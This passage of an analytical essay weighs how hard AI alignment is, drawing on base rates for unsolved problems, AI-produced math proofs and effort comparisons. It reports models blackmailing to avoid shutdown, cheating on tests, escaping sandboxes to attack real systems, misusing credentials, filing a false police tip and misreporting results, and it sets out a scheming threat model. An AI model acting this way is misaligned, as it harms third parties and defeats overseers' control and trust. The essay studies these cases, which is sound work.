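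They might not recover if someone fixed an AI's values permanently. Dai fears that religious or political groups could do this to prove their loyalty, before anyone had good reason to think their values were right. Under the fifth route the AI is obedient, so it would carry out the instruction. Christiano's separation is sound for the technical work, since researchers don't need a theory of morality to study whether a model follows instructions. But postponing the philosophy is safe only if nobody uses the controlled AI to make an irreversible choice in the meantime. Preventing that depends more on laws and on who controls the AI than on how quickly philosophers make progress.

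## Counts across fields: how often long-open problems get solved

Philosophy, computer security and fusion are on the pessimists' list because their problems have stayed open so long, so the list is a poor sample for estimating how often hard problems get solved. It excludes problems that researchers solved quickly, and would look the same whether quick solutions were common or rare.

### A sample of survivors

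Suppose researchers in 100 fields each start work on a hard problem, and each problem has a 2% chance of being solved in any year. After 50 years the expected number still open is

100 × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36

Researchers have solved 64 of the 100 problems, and each of the remaining 36 still has a 2% chance of being solved next year. Someone who picks four precedents from those 36 will find four fields that have failed for half a century.

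Long failure is some evidence of difficulty, because problems aren't equally hard and the harder ones tend to stay unsolved longer. If half of 100 problems have a 2% chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 0.1% chance, about 18 of the easier ones and 48 of the harder ones will remain after 50 years. A problem picked at random from those still unsolved then has a 72% chance of being one of the harder ones, up from 50% at the start.

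The evidence is much weaker for a young field like alignment. The chance of going twenty years without a solution is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 at 2% a year

0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98 at 0.1% a year

Twenty years of failure therefore favours the gloomier hypothesis by only about 1.5 to 1. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now give the gloomier one a probability of about 60%. After a century without a solution, the ratio would be nearly 7 to 1.

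The same person would have begun with about a 10% chance of a solution in any given decade, and after twenty years of failure would give the next decade about 8%. The forecast is low mainly because both assumed rates are low, and the failures have hardly changed it. To find realistic rates, someone has to list problems when people pose them and then count both the solved and the unsolved.

### Conjectures counted from the start

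Solved problems are fairly easy to count in mathematics, because mathematicians usually publish a conjecture with a date and agree on when someone has proved or refuted it. In 2010 *New Scientist* published a forecast by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland, based on how long 18 famous problems had taken to solve. They gave a roughly 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. A reader objected that the sample contained only solved problems. This is the reverse of the pessimists' error, because the sample leaves out every problem that is still open.

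Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been solved and 84 were still open. A constant solution rate of about 1% a year fitted the data reasonably well, which implies an average wait of about 100 years. They gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024, and it is still open.

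That 41% looks too high even on Hisano and Sornette's own figures. A rate of 1% a year from 2012 gives only about 11% by 2024. It gives 41% if the count starts in 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, but by 2012 four of those decades had already passed without a solution. They also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, though modest growth over twelve years wouldn't raise 11% to 41%.

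*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, to another list from Wikipedia. For each age, the method takes the conjectures that were still open and calculates the share settled at that age. A conjecture that is 30 years old and unsolved counts in the first 30 years of the calculation and then drops out, so the method can use open problems without guessing when they will be settled. The estimated half-life was 117 years, which means about 0.6% of open conjectures were settled each year.

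Both lists contain only conjectures that people remember. Easy ones that were solved within a few years seldom become famous, so the true rate for all conjectures is probably higher than the rate in these lists. Bergal also suspects that old conjectures are more likely to be remembered if someone solved them, which would make the rate in the lists too high.

David Hilbert's 23 problems are a useful check because he chose them in 1900, before anyone knew which would be solved. Chalmers counted about ten clear solutions by 2014, a rate of roughly 0.5% a year, or 1.2% if partial solutions are included. The rates from the two studies fall within that range.

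Rates like these imply a 6–10% chance of a solution in any decade. Those are low odds for anyone with a deadline, and a pessimist could reasonably find them more useful evidence than four hand-picked failures. But a yearly rate means little without knowing how many people were working on the problem. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that P versus NP has received 3,000 to 6,000 person-years of work since 1971, equivalent to 55 to 110 people working full time. A problem that attracts thousands of researchers, or capable machines, may be solved much sooner.

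Hisano and Sornette's main warning was that the history of mathematics has been too unsteady to support confident forecasts. They were thinking of population growth, but the events of 2026 are much stronger evidence of that unsteadiness.

### Two famous problems that fell in November

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859 (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It went unproven for 167 years, which made it a leading example of persistent failure. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

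The proof is 17 million lines long, but it is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

Under Bergal's half-life, a conjecture has a 37% chance of staying open for 167 years. The Riemann hypothesis didn't need to be exceptionally hard to stay open that long, and a forecaster in 2025 could have learned very little from its age about its chances of being solved in 2026.

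Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* traces to a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas have far more terms for larger grids. Computers can use shortcuts to calculate the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent.

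The proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n grid by addition and multiplication takes at least about

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps

for some positive constant c. A polynomial such as n⁵ equals 2^(5 log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n. The number of steps therefore grows faster than any polynomial.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Researchers had spent years developing an algebraic geometry programme for this problem, as a step towards P versus NP. The AI's proof used essentially none of that geometry. It split the problem into two cases and settled one by diagonalisation, a technique Fortnow had surveyed in 2000. Forecasters who judged the problem's prospects by progress on the geometric programme would have been misled, and alignment forecasters could make the same mistake.

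In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that P versus NP is now the biggest open problem in mathematics. He doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible neural network, and he thinks nobody has a good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen cooperate on a trip to the moon.

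A commenter under the post finds this overconfident, arguing that if AI can soon do centuries of mathematical research in months, being sure it will fail is like being sure that people would have failed for centuries. If 1% of open conjectures were solved each year, 300 years of work would solve 95% of them. That calculation assumes that more work of the usual kind will solve a problem, which Fortnow doubts. His own forecasts have also been too cautious. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs itself within five years.

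### Successes with a denominator

Choosing two famous proofs as evidence is as selective as choosing four famous failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced AI solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because companies have usually publicised the problems their systems solved without saying how many the systems attempted. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar complaint in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), describing scattered successes among many unreported failures.

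Several sets of results from 2026 do include the failures:

| Problems | System | Attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems linked to Paul Erdős | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 (3%) |
| Conjectures about integer sequences | AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | 44 (9%) |
| The same conjectures, up to $50 each | Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | 147 (30%) |
| A random 100 of them, up to $200 each | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 44 (44%) |
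| Erdős problems chosen for interest and difficulty, $300 each | GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 (3%) |
| Problems OpenAI gave an unreleased model | OpenAI's model | about 4,000 | under 10% |

The differences come largely from who chose the problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski 2026) ran the tests on integer sequences, using conjectures from an online encyclopedia. Google DeepMind's researchers had used an AI to pick ones that weren't famous and looked suitable for automated proof. Most had probably received little attention, and one prolific mathematician had proposed 37% of them. Thomas Bloom, by contrast, chose the 68 Erdős problems from 652 open ones because they were interesting and hard. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them when the test came out, and four other systems solved none.

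OpenAI's figure comes from its October release of 722 manuscripts, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes as 372 families of related results. Some make progress on a problem without fully solving it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Even so, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. A success rate below 10% can transform a field when each attempt takes few resources and the list of problems is long.

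Alignment is different because researchers need an answer to one particular problem. A system that solves 9% of 4,000 problems has done very well at mathematics, but the one problem someone cares about may still be unsolved.

### Why checkable answers fall first

Mathematics has changed faster than the other fields in this comparison, partly because a computer can check a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus writes a proof in Lean and tries again whenever Lean reports an error, according to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). It can fail thousands of times without doing any harm, and nobody has to read the failed attempts. A philosopher working this way would need a colleague to read every draft, and the colleague might be wrong.

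Good checking also lets researchers solve more problems by using more computing power. In Adamczewski's tests, each tenfold increase in spending per conjecture raised the share solved by about ten percentage points. Without a reliable check, extra attempts would mostly add to the pile of plausible arguments that someone has to sort through.

But a model with access to its own copy of Lean, the proof checker, could tamper with the software or change a definition to make the conjecture trivially true. Adamczewski therefore had the model work in one sealed environment, compiled its proof in a second and checked the result in a third. These precautions work because a proof doesn't change when someone checks it, whereas a model can behave differently.

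A proof can also be valid but prove the wrong statement. Left to Solve, a website that lets volunteers put their AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some were valid proofs of incorrectly stated problems. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof proves exactly that statement.

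Unless researchers can state the whole alignment problem exactly, they may get quick help from AI only with the parts they can state exactly, such as proving that a piece of monitoring software has no memory errors. The 2026 proofs are much weaker evidence that AI will quickly help with the other parts.

### Alignment in person-years

Years are a crude measure when a field's size changes so much, and *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares effort instead. Its scale comes from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic that ranks how difficult alignment might be, from trivial to impossible.

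| Field | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, unfinished | since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, unfinished | since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

The essay then compares alignment with each of the older fields after the same amount of work. At 10,000 person-years, near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, steam-engine safety would have been in the 1880s and almost finished. Rocketry would have been in about 1950, when engineers in New Mexico had test-fired captured German V-2s and were starting to design something better. The essay's guess that alignment is 10–20% done is based on the judgment that it has got further than rocketry had by then but isn't nearly finished. If progress were proportional to effort, alignment would take 50,000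 to 100,000 person-years in total.

These numbers are less certain than they look because they come from language models that disagreed. In one pair of estimates for alignment, Claude's highest figure, 12,000 person-years, was ChatGPT's lowest. The essay finds no clear reason for the difference and keeps the full range.

The totals also depend heavily on what is counted. About two-thirds of the steam-engine total is the work of boiler inspectors, who mostly applied known rules. Without them, the total falls to between roughly 2,600 and 9,500 person-years, and alignment may already have used more than that. The Apollo figure covers all the engineering needed to reach the Moon, while the steam-engine figure covers only safety.

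A more basic objection is that person-years don't measure how hard it is to find a new idea. The essay's estimate for finishing P versus NP is 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, in the same range as steam-engine safety, although P versus NP is far higher on Olah's scale. The author accepts that beyond Apollo the scale measures how much a problem needs a change of approach that money can't easily buy. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky think alignment needs such a change. If they are right, much of the work so far won't count towards the total, and nobody can say what share of that total is done.

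The author doubts this, because safety work in most fields consists of adding precautions and fixing weaknesses until a system is safe enough. This describes boilers and aircraft reasonably well, but engineers learned which precautions they needed from explosions and crashes. Also, both finished projects on the list succeeded. A project that took a million person-years and never worked would be just as relevant, and leaving such projects out makes it easier to assume that enough effort will succeed.

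### The optimists' list

Optimists also choose their precedents by outcome. The best known is powered flight. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and in 1942 he ran the first controlled one. Optimists conclude that a problem can feel as hopeless to the people working on it two years before it is solved as fifty years before. If so, alignment researchers' despair is weak evidence of how close they are to a solution.

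That is a fair warning against reading too much into despair, but it doesn't show that a solution is near. People repeat Wright's remark because he was so wrong, and researchers who said "fifty years" and were right, or too hopeful, don't make good anecdotes. Estimating the odds would require collecting gloomy forecasts before their outcomes were known and counting how many came true.

Flight also seems like a sudden success only if we start counting from the Wrights. George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799, so the idea took more than a century to work. A list of persistent failures written in 1900 could have included it.

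If research is unpredictable, people may learn to build a superintelligence much sooner than expected, just as they may learn to align one. Building it before they can align it might kill everyone, while solving alignment early does no harm, so greater uncertainty about both fields can weaken the case for optimism as well as support it.

Each side presents its list as an "outside view", a forecast based on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the case at hand. This works well for predicting when a student will finish a thesis, because there are thousands of earlier theses and little doubt that they are comparable. Yudkowsky has long complained that people use the term for much looser comparisons. Anyone who decides which past cases resemble a new technology is relying on their own theory of how it works, which is an inside view. Calling the result an outside view makes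 it sound more objective than it is.

The complaint applies equally to pessimists who cite fusion and optimists who cite flight. The Wrights could see within seconds whether a glider worked, and they could repair it and try again. People who choose flight as the precedent assume that alignment researchers will get such feedback when it matters, while those who choose philosophy assume they won't.

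## Observations of AI systems: the features the precedents leave out

Companies now sell AI systems capable enough to deceive a user or break into a server, so since 2025 researchers have been able to check directly some of the guesses about alignment that people had drawn from fusion, flight and other fields. The record is short and much of it comes from the companies themselves, but it is the best evidence about several features of alignment that the four older fields lacked.

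### Changing the system itself

AI developers choose the text and rewards that shape a model, can read much of what it writes as it works, and can retrain it if they dislike the result, whereas security engineers can't retrain the people who attack their software.

In early 2025 this advantage seemed small. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that models learned bad behavior from heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic, though he says later events did not bear out its concerns.

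Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment is automated auditing. An auditor AI receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model being tested can prevent only by harming someone, and tries to provoke that model into misbehaving. Another AI judges the transcript. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned by this measure than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Blackmail and similar behaviour fell to almost zero after fairly simple additions to the training data and rewards. Anthropic now traces the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

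Six months is fast compared with the decades that programmers spent on memory errors, but the fix was narrow. Case studies that Anthropic published in summer 2026, after the progress on blackmail, describe agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These cases show that a score near zero on one kind of misbehaviour is little evidence about other kinds. They aren't evidence that models got worse, since researchers naturally look for subtler failures once they have removed the obvious ones.

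New models don't always improve on old ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents that model as the company's best at understanding what users intend. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one blogger's judgment, though most of the user reactions he collected were negative too. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released the same month, matched or beat the company's recent models on most of its alignment measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

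Developers may also be losing one of their best ways to see what a model is doing. Many models reason in ordinary language before they answer, and this "chain of thought" sometimes reveals a plan to cheat. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares think companies will misuse their ability to retrain AIs. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an imagined young AI that openly tells its operators it will betray them when it matures. The company blames alarmist training data and trains the AI to stop saying so, which in effect trains it to deceive. This could happen, but Anthropic did something closer to the opposite with Opus 4.5. Its researchers found and removed a set of training data that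 was making the model more likely to recognise tests. Leike reports that the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned.

### What customers pay for

Software buyers can't see whether a program is secure, but they soon notice when an AI assistant ignores instructions. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025) describes deception and flattery bad enough that companies withdrew new versions of their models. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Altman promised to put more work into making its successors "nice to work with".

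The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that safety will matter more to customers as they give AI systems more important work, but in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) he doubts that markets will adapt in time. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell thinks companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the level of risk that people accept from nuclear reactors. At aviation's pace, a millionfold improvement would take about 150 years, since it requires three successive hundredfold improvements. AI developers could improve much faster than aircraft makers did because they can release a new model every few months, but aircraft makers had crashes to learn from and passengers who could recognise a crash.

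Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to banks, and conclude that a company that looks incompetent at something outside its core business often is. In 2025 many banks still required capitals and special characters in passwords, although the man who wrote the US guidelines behind that rule had apologised for them in 2017. The comparison works for hidden misalignment, which customers can't see and won't pay to remove, but much less well for everyday obedience, because that is a large part of what AI companies sell.

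### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the investigations that followed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff didn't realise their models had escaped a second time until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it.

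Other agents had been active on a German coding wiki since mid-May and had made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI knew about this for weeks but didn't announce it because it considered the case similar to ones it had already shared. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

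Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that some of its models had also reached real systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code and that Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the released products, but Anthropic says they had their usual safety training.

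In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some of them on US government websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives details of several:

- Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation.
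- Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file on a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally costs money.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 had orders to stop before the last step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.
- Haiku 4.5 also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

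These cases show that agents now get around obstacles without being told to. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies put much of the blame for the earlier break-ins on operational mistakes and on very hard or even impossible tasks that drove the agents to cheat. This is the strong optimisation without malice that Yudkowsky described.

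The cases also show that developers' ability to inspect their systems helps less when nobody is inspecting them. Haiku sent its tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The delay did little harm because the police had marked the tip as spam, but a more serious action could have done a great deal of harm in that time.

These incidents are poor evidence that any of the models has hidden goals. Haiku seems to have been writing sample text for a form, and a model that attacks a website because it thinks the website is part of an exercise is roughly following instructions. Published incidents also cannot show that models lack hidden goals, because a model that concealed its aims well would not appear on the list.

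The number of incidents doesn't give a rate either. OpenAI had no standard for deciding which cases to publish, so its 19 are the ones it chose to share or that outsiders forced into the open. Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts found four models that had reached the open internet, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. That small number is weak reassurance, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to do this.

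All these failures were survivable, and the companies could learn from them. OpenAI, for example, modelled a new test for GPT-6 Astra on the Hugging Face break-in. Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about whether such lessons will still apply to much more capable systems.

### Practising on weaker models

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that AI is becoming safer the way cars and aircraft did. OpenAI never solved alignment between GPT-1 and GPT-5, but it released models, saw what went wrong and patched it, and the models became far more controllable. Like Kraus, Barnett and his co-authors expect no sharp line between harmless and unstoppable systems. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to be in a similar position for a long time.

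Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he expects what researchers learn now to carry over. Researchers can also deliberately make a model misaligned so that they can study it and test ways of correcting it. Such a model is called a "model organism", after laboratory animals such as the fruit fly.

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, makes the most detailed case for doubting that these lessons will carry over, though he thinks most of today's models are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical person, he would probably pick Claude's. But like Leike, he thinks researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems, because people can still read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong. When they can't, they will have no correct answers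 to train models on.

Misbehaving models have also been easy to catch so far because they are bad at playing the characters they adopt. Hubinger thinks of a model as able to play many characters, including its own idea of a scheming superintelligence. A weak model plays that character poorly, so training removes the character. A much more capable model might play it well enough to earn high rewards, and the character would also be better at hiding.

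The danger that worries him most has four steps:

1. Companies train AIs to pursue goals over long periods, for example by running a business. Money and influence help with almost any such goal, so the training rewards seeking them.
2. With enough of this training, the AI becomes an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. Most agents of this kind have a reason to behave well during training, because it stops anyone from changing their goals.
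4. Training that looks only at results can't distinguish such an agent from an aligned one, so nothing pushes its goals back towards what the developers wanted.

In late 2025 Hubinger thought companies had done too little long-term training to find out whether this happens. The third step looks the weakest. It may be true of most mathematically possible agents, but developers don't pick agents at random. They start with a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and they can train it early on to accept correction.

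Good results on weaker systems can also mislead even when the systems aren't deceptive. Newton's mechanics passed almost every test for two centuries, and one of the few signs of error was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Engineers can still use the theory to put a satellite into orbit, but it would fail badly for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light, a speed those tests didn't cover.

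Optimists answer that nobody has to make the whole jump at once, because each aligned model can help supervise a slightly more capable successor. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of preserving alignment. The chance that ten steps in a row all succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

This is too pessimistic if developers can notice a mistake at one step and fix it at the next. It could be too optimistic if a misaligned model helps train its successor, because the model could pass on its goals and leave a more capable system to make any attempt to gain power.

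All this has to happen before a deadline, which the older fields didn't have. Leike warns that AI has begun to automate AI research, so capabilities may soon improve much faster and leave less time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the deadline is further away than it looks. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, when the length of real tasks its models could finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than influential forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and forecasters have more often underestimated progress. But if Naam is right, researchers will get more practice on weaker models before they need to succeed on the first critical try.

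In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, models did real damage partly because they believed their situation wasn't real. Pessimists usually worry about the opposite effect, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Testers therefore need to know what a model thinks its situation is, as well as what it did. Anthropic examined the internals of Opus 4.5 to estimate how much its awareness of tests had improved its results, and concluded that the effect was small compared with the real progress. Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

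### Can the pessimists' theory be tested?

Barnett and his co-authors complain that nothing a current model does could count as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that its developers trained it repeatedly to seem friendly, so its friendliness reveals little about its goals. Barnett and his co-authors compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

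Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour, such as blackmail in tests and the xAI chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", as evidence that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that blackmail and antisemitism are thoroughly human. A commenter under the essay considered this reply irrelevant, because a superintelligence with ordinary selfish human motives could be disastrous too.

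If bad behaviour counts as evidence for the pessimists' theory, good behaviour must count as at least some evidence against it. For example, if their theory gives a 30% chance that a model will resort to blackmail in a test and the optimists' theory gives 10%, someone who initially considers the two theories equally likely should put the pessimists' theory at 75% after seeing blackmail and at about 44% after a test without it. Good behaviour shifts the estimate less than blackmail does in this example.

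An argument about future systems can be sound without experiments on present ones, as some of the pessimists' defenders say, and many safety arguments work this way. But theories about how training goes wrong can often be partly tested in advance. In early 2024 Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that training a model simply to predict text would produce a catastrophically misaligned one. Developers then built much larger models without seeing this happen, and he lowered the figure to 1–5%. He also wants researchers to build model organisms for his four-step danger. If models kept accepting correction after heavy training on long-term business tasks, the third step would look much less likely.

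In one version of the theory, a system behaves perfectly until it is certain to win. No test that people could survive would show whether this version is true. It could still be true, but it is hard to see what could justify MIRI's leaders in putting the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if so much of the case rests on a claim that nobody can check.

### AI as an alignment researcher

No earlier field could hand part of its research to the thing it was studying. Leike thinks people need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He expects to be able to check its work because alignment research is his team's speciality.

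By the end of 2025, Claude was doing much of the routine work of Anthropic's alignment team, including writing almost all of its research code and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would rather lose 10–25% of their staff than their AI tools. These findings suggest that AI is useful to researchers, but they don't measure how much of the alignment problem researchers have solved.

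A few parts of alignment research have a score that an AI can try to raise. One is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which measures how well a strong model learns from a weak supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 90% after training on correct answers. If it gets 81% after training on the supervisor's flawed answers instead, then

PGR = (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.7

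The strong model has recovered 70% of the gap. Researchers can calculate this figure only because they know the correct answers and hide them from the supervisor. If a system knew more than anyone, nobody would have the answers needed to calculate such a figure.

Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. He admits he doesn't really know why. Much of alignment research consists of tasks like these, including deciding which experiments are worth running.

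Tests of AI on similar work in other subjects are discouraging so far. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's general index of capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings.

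In an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. A similar mistake would be dangerous in alignment research, because it could make a model look incapable of something it can do in a safety test.

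Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, Inc. Russia reports. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who posed the problems. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, mostly because the systems described work they hadn't done. More time didn't help. The best system typically took 1.3 hours, while one of the poor performers averaged 19.5. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also performed best, so its lead deserves some suspicion. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time.

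Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect better AI researchers to solve alignment, because they think an AI able to solve it could also deceive people, who wouldn't be able to tell its good proposals from traps. Leike would instead use an AI well below that level, whose work people can still follow. He would also have AIs try many ideas and replicate the promising results many times. A commenter under his essay objects that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement proves little. Epoch's results somewhat support this objection, because the models preferred their own output to better human work.

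Barak raises a different problem. He argues that there will be no gap between the first AI that can do expert research and the widespread use of powerful AI, and that companies will already be using AI in dangerous settings before it can do all of alignment research. He expects safety to need many layers of protection, built in advance, rather than one brilliant discovery. Hubinger calls automated alignment research a very good plan but wants people to keep working on the hard parts themselves, partly because they otherwise couldn't judge what the AI produced.

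### How estimates have changed

Some researchers have become much less worried. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job a month earlier because he thought current methods would be enough. The Transformer article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports both changes and attributes the drop in worry partly to models having learned much about human values from human writing. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand those values.

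Hubinger's estimates have moved much less. In 2024 he gave a 10–15% chance of catastrophe from misaligned characters, 20–25% from long-term training, and 5–10% from learning to predict text. If the three dangers are independent, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic was 32–43%. The good news of the past two years mostly concerns text prediction, the danger he always thought least likely. Lowering that estimate to 1–5% and leaving the others unchanged reduces the total only to 29–39%.

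These are the opinions of a few individuals, and a researcher who changes sides is more likely to make the news than one who doesn't. They also don't all estimate the same thing. Ryan Greenblatt thinks misalignment would carry a 7% risk of existential catastrophe if governments cooperated and companies invested heavily in safety, and a higher risk if they didn't. Such an estimate is partly a forecast about politics, so two people could agree about how hard alignment is and still give very different numbers.
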